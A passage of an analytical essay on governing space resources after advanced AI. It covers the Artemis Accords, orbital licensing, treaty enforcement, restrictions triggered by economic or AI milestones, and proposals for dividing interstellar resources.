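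The Artemis Accords would make such an arrangement a "safety zone", an area around an operation where others are expected to give notice and coordinate. Signatories should keep these zones to a reasonable size, end them when the operation ends, and respect free access. These conditions make a zone weaker than a property right, but an operator could extend the operation and its zone indefinitely by replacing equipment as it wears out. The Moon Agreement is stricter. It lets a station use only the area it needs and forbids it from impeding free access, but this rule binds none of the countries likely to get there first.

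Barentine and Venkatesan expect that latecomers will have to settle for sites that don't interfere with existing operations. On the peaks, a rule against interference would benefit whoever arrived first.

### Orbital data centres and who gets an orbit

SpaceX has already proposed something similar in orbit around Earth rather than the Sun. In January 2026 it applied to the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) for permission to launch up to a million satellites that would serve as solar-powered data centres for AI. 80,000 Hours counts just over 10,000 satellites operating in low orbit in mid-2025, so the fleet could be about a hundred times as large as all of those combined. One company would then own a very large set of solar collectors, with an AI industry to use the power.

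No international body allocates low orbits. National regulators license satellites, and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, coordinates the radio frequencies they use. Operators apply through their governments, and a later applicant generally has to avoid interfering with an earlier one. To stop companies from reserving frequencies for satellites they never launch, governments agreed in 2019 on deadlines for large constellations. An operator must have 10% of its satellites in orbit within two years of the end of an initial seven-year period, half within five years and all within seven. The FCC, the US regulator, also sets deadlines, which SpaceX asked it to waive.

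A licence of this kind lets its holder transmit for a limited time but gives no title to an orbit. In practice it can still determine who uses the orbit, because two fleets can't safely fill the same narrow band of altitude unless their operators coordinate closely. The second to arrive has to work around the first. The same could happen with the data centres even if the radio rules worked perfectly. SpaceX plans to send most of its data by laser, which ITU frequency rules don't cover, so the main international system for sharing orbits would have less control over the largest fleet in orbit.

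It also matters which regulator decides. Barentine and Venkatesan report that the United States accounted for more than half of launches to low orbit in 2025 and operates a clear majority of working satellites. The FCC therefore acts for one country when it makes decisions about a shared region, and foreign governments can comment or complain but have no vote.

Governments resist open claims to orbits. In March 2024, according to the Dutch Treaty Database, Colombia declared that a segment of geostationary orbit was Colombian. This orbit is the ring above the equator where satellites keep pace with Earth's rotation. France objected to Colombia's interpretation of the Outer Space Treaty in January 2025, according to the UK government's record of the treaty. Colombia has no fleet filling that segment. Other governments would have much less to object to if a company filled an orbit with a licence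 and without claiming sovereignty.

### Who would enforce the rules

The Outer Space Treaty has no court and no inspectors. Under Article XII, states may visit each other's installations on the Moon and other celestial bodies, provided they give notice and allow visits in return. Collectors orbiting the Sun are not on a celestial body, so this right would not apply to them. Article VII makes a launching state liable for damage, but payment has depended on diplomacy. After a Soviet nuclear-powered satellite scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about six million Canadian dollars and eventually received three million.

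Barentine and Venkatesan doubt that the Outer Space Treaty can withstand the present rush into space. They are astronomers, and acknowledge that they aren't scholars of war or international relations. They argue that the treaty depends on goodwill, has no sure way to settle disputes, and didn't anticipate private companies on today's scale. States are also turning to agreements outside it, such as the Artemis Accords. Barentine and Venkatesan compare the treaty to the League of Nations, which failed to prevent the Second World War. They still call it "our best option to date", but want the law to recognise space as an environment and to make licences conditional on environmental impact.

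Many space lawyers see the treaty's generality as a strength. They regard it as a kind of constitution, whose principles later treaties and national laws can fill in. At a US Senate hearing in 2017, the space lawyers James Dunstan, Laura Montgomery and Matthew Schaefer advised against amending it. A book on the treaty's first fifty years from IDSA, an Indian defence think tank, concludes that it "has largely ensured responsible conduct", though it points out gaps in the rules on weapons. Governments also still work within the treaty. According to the United Nations' transcript *Outer Space*, the American delegation at a 2026 UN legal meeting called the existing framework effective and saw no need for more binding agreements, and the Czech delegation backed work on carrying out the treaty's article on sharing information.

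The treaty's history partly supports the lawyers. Four later treaties built on it. According to UNOOSA's *Status of International Agreements relating to activities in outer space* (2025), those on rescuing astronauts and on liability have 100 parties each, and the one on registering space objects has 76. The Moon Agreement, the only one of the four that tries to govern who benefits from resources, has 17. States have been willing to build on the treaty where cooperation requires little of them, but most have refused where they might lose a valuable share of resources.

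For the same reason, states' long record of complying with the treaty is weak evidence that they will keep doing so. No state has annexed a celestial body since 1967, but none could have made money by doing so, let alone gained a billionfold increase in energy.

The law is stronger than this suggests when a company acts alone. The company's staff, bank accounts and launch sites are on Earth, where its government can revoke its licence or seize its assets, and Article VI gives other states grounds to demand that it do so. But the government might want its company to win. Other countries would then have to enforce the law through sanctions or the threat of force, which would become less effective as the company's industry in space needed less from Earth.

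## Choosing a restriction and getting it adopted

### Ban, permit or norm

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse list outright bans on owning or using space resources, a requirement to get United Nations approval first, and widely endorsed norms as possible restrictions, but they don't rank them.

| Restriction | What it would stop | Who must agree | How a breach would show | How it could fail |
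|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on owning | Sales of ore and loans secured on it | Countries whose laws now allow ownership | Sales contracts, mining licences | The miner uses everything itself and sells nothing |
| Ban on using | Mines and collectors, whoever owns them | Every country able to build them | Launches, waste heat, inspections | No size limit, so it blocks harmless projects and loses support |
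| UN approval | Projects without a permit | Launching countries and the body that votes | A launch without a permit | Vetoes block everything, or countries ignore the vote |
| Norm | Projects whose backers fear for their reputation | Nobody formally | Public protest | The prize outweighs the embarrassment |

A ban on ownership would miss the main danger, because the operator of a solar collector swarm could use the power to run its own AI without selling any. A ban on use would cover the swarm, but it would also outlaw the first small mines, which threaten nobody. In an August 2025 essay for Forethought, MacAskill suggests a narrower ban that covers only certain types or quantities of resources.

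How UN approval would work depends on which body votes. In the Security Council, the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France each have a veto. The UN's space committee decides by consensus, so any of its hundred or so members could block a project. The General Assembly votes by majority, but on a matter like this it can only make recommendations. In a later essay, MacAskill asks for "multilateral" approval instead, which would let a smaller group of spacefaring countries decide. They would probably decide faster, but excluded countries would have little reason to respect the result.

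Hasin (2021), in *Developing a Global Order for Space Resources*, objects to designing one comprehensive regime because countries and companies have such different goals and abilities, and prefers rules that evolve. Evolving rules seem sensible for the first lunar mines but risky if industry can double every few months, since negotiators would have to keep up.

The quickest way to get a restriction adopted may be through the United States alone. A commenter on *Space governance problem profile*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, thinks American policy is easier to influence than broad international agreements. SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying, according to Forethought's *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance (with Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson)* (2026). A condition in American launch licences would then cover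 almost everything that leaves Earth.

But the American government is moving the other way. Salter (2026) reports in *How do we settle the final frontier?* that on 3 November 2026 the White House proclaimed the Solar System "open to exploration, development, use" and a permanent presence by American citizens. SpaceX has told investors that it plans factories on the Moon to build satellites from lunar material.

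### Which resources to cover

A limit on the number of objects in Earth orbit would be the easiest to check, because radar already tracks satellites. The national regulators that license satellites would have to agree to it. But the limit would do little to stop a first mover, because a company could launch fewer, larger satellites, and most of the energy and material in space is outside Earth orbit.

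Restricting the use of resources in the rest of the Solar System would address the danger of one country dominating the others, but the rule would have to distinguish an ordinary mine from a bid for dominance. A limit on how much solar power each owner could collect might do this. If the limit were 170 gigawatts, or 1% of humanity's present energy use, an owner would reach it with only about 400 square kilometres of collectors at 30% efficiency. Its supply would still have to double more than 36 times to reach a billion times humanity's present use, so other countries would have time to react to a breach. A leading country could get around the limit by dividing its collectors among several companies or friendly governments.

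Checking compliance would require some record of who is building what. An early version exists for the Moon in the Lunar Ledger, a database where operators can share data about their missions. The Open Lunar Foundation, the organisation behind it, explains in *The Moon* that it wants countries to agree on rules before anyone draws the first perimeter there. A voluntary register won't expose a determined cheat, but it makes an unregistered project look suspicious.

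### How long it should last, and what should start it

A permanent ban would be the hardest to get adopted and the most harmful if it turned out to be a mistake. Countries would give up less under a temporary ban, but whoever is ahead could prepare until it lapses. Under an if–then agreement, countries would give up almost nothing until its condition is met, which should make it easier to sign. Its weakness is that whoever is ahead will have a strong incentive to deny that the condition has been met. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest two possible conditions.

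One threshold is a space economy worth 1% of Earth's. World output was about $110 trillion in 2024, so the threshold would have been about $1.1 trillion. Industry estimates put the space economy at roughly $610 billion, but much of that is satellite television, broadband and navigation.

| What counts as the space economy | Value in 2024 | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, including satellite services | $610 billion | 0.55% |
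| Everything except commercial products and services | about $320 billion | 0.3% |
| Only goods made from off-world materials | almost nothing | almost 0% |

The middle row assumes the same split as in 2021, when commercial products and services made up $224 billion of a $469 billion total. Under the widest definition, another $490 billion a year from broadband or orbital data centres would trigger the restriction before anyone had mined an asteroid. Under the narrowest, those data centres wouldn't count, and the restriction would start only once off-world manufacturing was worth more than a trillion dollars. That manufacturing might never appear in sales figures if a swarm used all its output to build more of itself. A limit on power would avoid this problem.

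An off-world economy at 1% of Earth's would match it after fewer than seven doublings. That would take about 17 years if it doubled every 2.5 years, but only a little over three if it doubled every six months. Governments negotiated the Outer Space Treaty and brought it into force in under two years, but the Law of the Sea Convention, which covers mining on the deep seabed, took from 1973 to 1994. The rules would therefore have to be agreed in advance and take effect when the off-world economy reached 1%. If negotiations only started at that point, off-world industry could overtake Earth's before they ended. Late statistics would leave even less time. With a six-month doubling time and figures that arrive a year late, the true share would already be 4% when statisticians announced 1%.

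The other condition is the start of an intelligence explosion, which would come before robots had built much in space and so leave more time. Elsewhere in the paper, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest dating the start to when AI has automated half the labour of machine-learning researchers. Half is hard to define because, if AI writes all the code while people choose the experiments, AI's share depends on whether one counts hours, output or pay. People also move to whatever AI can't yet do, so a laboratory's staff could stay fully employed after AI had taken over most of their old work. AI companies also hold the best evidence, and some of them may want to build in space.

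Outside tests don't settle whether AI has reached the marker. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), the evaluation group METR reported that the length of task AI can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. Task length here means the time a skilled person would need for tasks that AI completes half the time, not the share of a laboratory's work that AI does. At that pace, it would grow another tenfold during a year of argument over whether AI had reached the marker. Governments could reduce the risk of acting too late by letting either condition start the restriction. This would cause more false alarms, but they would do little harm if the restriction covered only projects far larger than any yet attempted.

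### Missions to other stars

MacAskill and Moorhouse treat missions beyond the Solar System separately and want them to require a high degree of international consensus. They think governments might accept this in a new treaty because few people in space law pay attention to such missions. MacAskill later proposed adding this requirement to national laws too, or allowing only missions verified as scientific.

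The exception for science would be easy to abuse. Hardly anyone would want to require a vote on missions like Voyager 1 and 2, which have already reached interstellar space. But if a self-copying payload can weigh 30 grams, as Armstrong and Sandberg assume, a scientific probe could carry one. A better rule would forbid anything aboard that can build or copy itself, and inspectors would have to check for this before launch.

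The restriction would also have to define "a high degree" of consensus as a number. If all 118 parties to the Outer Space Treaty had to agree, any one of them could prevent settlement forever. A two-thirds threshold would require 79 countries, which might not include the United States or China.

Fast probes would be hard to launch unnoticed. Accelerating one kilogram to 99% of light speed takes about as much energy as humanity now uses in nine hours. Reaching 1% of light speed takes only the energy a one-gigawatt power station produces in 75 minutes. A country could hide that, but the probe would need more than 400 years to reach the nearest star, and faster probes could overtake it.

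Governments' lack of interest makes this clause easy to adopt, but a government that signed without much thought might abandon it once it realised what it had given up. The clause would still be worth having, because a government that wanted to launch would have to break a promise rather than decline to make one.

Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) describes how space settlement might eventually begin with limits on what each colony could do. Every probe would carry a superintelligent AI able to overpower the colony that probe founded. The AI would enforce a short code: respect others' property, don't destroy the universe, and don't create suffering on an astronomical scale. It would also stop further probes from leaving without a copy of itself. Forethought acknowledges that this would lock in the code and that a bug shared by every copy could endanger all the colonies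 at once. Forethought would probably oppose the idea without strong guarantees that the AI would enforce nothing else. Governments might therefore need to keep a launch ban in place while they decided on the code.

### Would other countries step in?

MacAskill and Moorhouse think other countries are more likely to intervene, while they still can, if the law clearly forbids what the leader is doing. This is plausible because a government will more readily impose sanctions or threaten force if it expects others to join in, and a clear rule gives them all the same moment to act. For example, after Iraq annexed Kuwait in August 1990, the Security Council authorised force within four months, and a coalition drove the Iraqi army out early the next year. But Iraq was much weaker than the coalition.

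Other governments must also notice a breach in time. A commenter on *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, another forum post, imagines a country expanding slowly and stealthily from existing mining and manufacturing in space until it reaches a critical mass. If the country's industry doubled every six months and other governments took two years to notice, agree and act, that industry would have grown sixteenfold. A legal limit would then work only if those governments could still reverse an expansion to sixteen times the limit.

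A leader could also withdraw from the agreement. North Korea announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, despite years of warning and pressure. A space treaty could require more than the one year's notice that the Outer Space Treaty requires, or keep its limits in force for projects already under way. These terms would make a breach clearer, but other countries would still have to respond.

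The theory is weakest against the United States, the country most likely to lead. The Forethought podcast on launch dominance discusses how rivals might respond if the United States tried to keep them out of space, including by jamming, hacking, ground-based lasers and strikes on launch sites. A strike would mean attacking a nuclear power on its own territory, which few governments would risk to enforce a rule about asteroids. Avi Parrack, a former Forethought researcher, expects the United States to build the means to exclude rivals but hold back from using them. If he is right, other countries would depend on American restraint for their access to space.

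*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* suggests a treaty between the United States and China that a superintelligent AI would enforce, so neither side would have to start a fight to uphold it. The proposal assumes that developers already know how to align such a system, and both governments would have to believe that they do.

### Will there be a major agreement by 2027?

MacAskill and Moorhouse base their 2027 forecast on private correspondence and a UN discussion paper about UNISPACE IV, a fourth UN conference on outer space. The first three, in 1968, 1982 and 1999, produced recommendations and declarations, but no treaties. A fourth would be a good place to raise the subject of a restriction, but countries would be unlikely to settle it there.

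The more relevant talks are in the Legal Subcommittee of the UN's space committee. According to The Space Review, the subcommittee is still discussing whether mining needs a legal framework and what form it should take. Governments set up a working group on space resources in 2021, which plans to finish recommended principles in 2027. The General Assembly could then adopt these in a non-binding resolution.

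So 2027 could bring an agreement, but probably not a treaty. The United States sees no need for more binding agreements, and its November proclamation suggests the same position. Non-binding principles could still matter, because much of the Outer Space Treaty came from a declaration that the General Assembly adopted in 1963. Someone could use this opportunity to propose a sentence stating that permission for small-scale mining does not extend to projects above a certain size.

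### Expiry dates or lasting bargains

MacAskill and Moorhouse have since emphasised different dangers. In his August 2025 essay, MacAskill worries most about locking in a bad decision. He wants to delay large-scale extraction and settlement, and to have major new laws and institutions expire, perhaps after 20 years, unless governments renew them. Since AI might bring a great deal of change within 20 years, he also suggests that a law could expire after a certain amount of computation.

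MacAskill's model is Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. Its members began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. He argues that the temporary terms helped persuade other countries to join the United States. The renegotiation also benefited those countries, because the United States gave up its initial majority of the votes. But satellites wear out and members could redistribute shares in the network, whereas nobody could recall a settlement probe launched after an agreement lapsed.

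80,000 Hours warns that serious delays may require more multilateral agreement than is feasible, given the commercial and military incentives to expand. It sees more promise in deciding beforehand how to allocate property and resolve disputes.

Moorhouse worries more about waiting too long. His *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (Forethought, 2026) develops the paper's case for striking some bargains before anyone knows who will win. In his example, the United States and China are each equally likely to end up with 10,000 units of resources or 1. Each cares about the logarithm of what it gets, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much as going from 100 to 1,000. Each side therefore values the gamble only as much as a guaranteed √(10,000 × 1) = 100 units, whereas an equal split would give it 5,000.

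The equal split stays attractive over a wide range of odds. A side with probability *p* of winning prefers it as long as

*p* × ln(10,000) < ln(5,000)

which means *p* below about 0.92. Both sides would therefore accept it unless one of them was more than 92% likely to win. As with the paper's own version of this bargain, governments that valued every unit equally would gain nothing.

An expiry date could defeat the purpose of such a bargain. If a sharing agreement ran out after one side had won, the winner would have no reason to renew it. The default at expiry therefore matters more than the length of the term. If the agreement ends unless everyone renews it, the stronger side only has to wait. If it continues until everyone agrees to end it, the weaker side keeps its protection, but a bad agreement is harder to escape. A temporary ban on interstellar launches could use the first rule,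 and a promise to share the Solar System's resources could use the second.

Moorhouse lists expiry dates and limits on the kinds of resources covered as ways to make a deal modest enough to hold. He also suggests that the two powers could grow in step, each retaliating if the other took more than its share. This would work only if each could see what the other was doing and no single breach could be decisive. He considers resource-sharing between major powers the most promising kind of early deal but also the least tractable.

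The record of arms control supports his caution. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) points out that START and New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, lasted a few decades before expiring in 2026, while the Iran nuclear deal barely lasted two years. A treaty meant to be permanent may still collapse within a decade.

### Dividing the stars

A ban on launches would leave open who eventually gets the stars. *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026 as a recommendation rather than a prediction, includes a plan for this. In the scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. In the epilogue, people receive claims to distant resources and can sell those claims. Some rules would apply everywhere, including bans on slavery and torture, though superintelligent AI might have to work out exactly what those bans cover.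 According to Astral Codex Ten, the team kept the details out of the main text because it feared that auctions of galaxies would put off readers in Washington.

One critic objects that tradable claims would make today's inequality permanent, because the rich could buy up galaxies from people who needed money or didn't understand what they were selling. Something similar happened in Russia in the 1990s, when many citizens sold their shares in privatised companies cheaply and a few buyers gained control. A reader commenting on *AI 2040* doubts this would happen with galaxies. If everyone received about a ten-billionth of the reachable universe, there might not be enough money on Earth to buy out more than a small minority.

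The critic's first remedy is to make the shares inalienable, so that nobody could sell them, borrow against them or lease them for a thousand years. This would prevent a buyout, but it would also block trades that both sides wanted, and someone would have to detect disguised sales. The second is to allocate resources in stages, starting with everything within 1,000 light years and deciding on each more distant shell later. A circle of that radius covers about 0.04% of the Milky Way's disc, so a mistake in the first round would affect a tiny part of the whole. But settlers would use the nearest stars as bases to reach the rest, so the winners of the first round could have an advantage in later ones.

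Both remedies work only if people's legal claims are still honored. *On owning galaxies* (2026) calls it a failure of imagination to expect property rights to survive the arrival of superintelligence. If they don't, a ban on selling shares won't make those shares worth any more. Like the launch ban, any scheme for dividing the stars therefore depends on an enforcer that the most powerful party cannot overrule.
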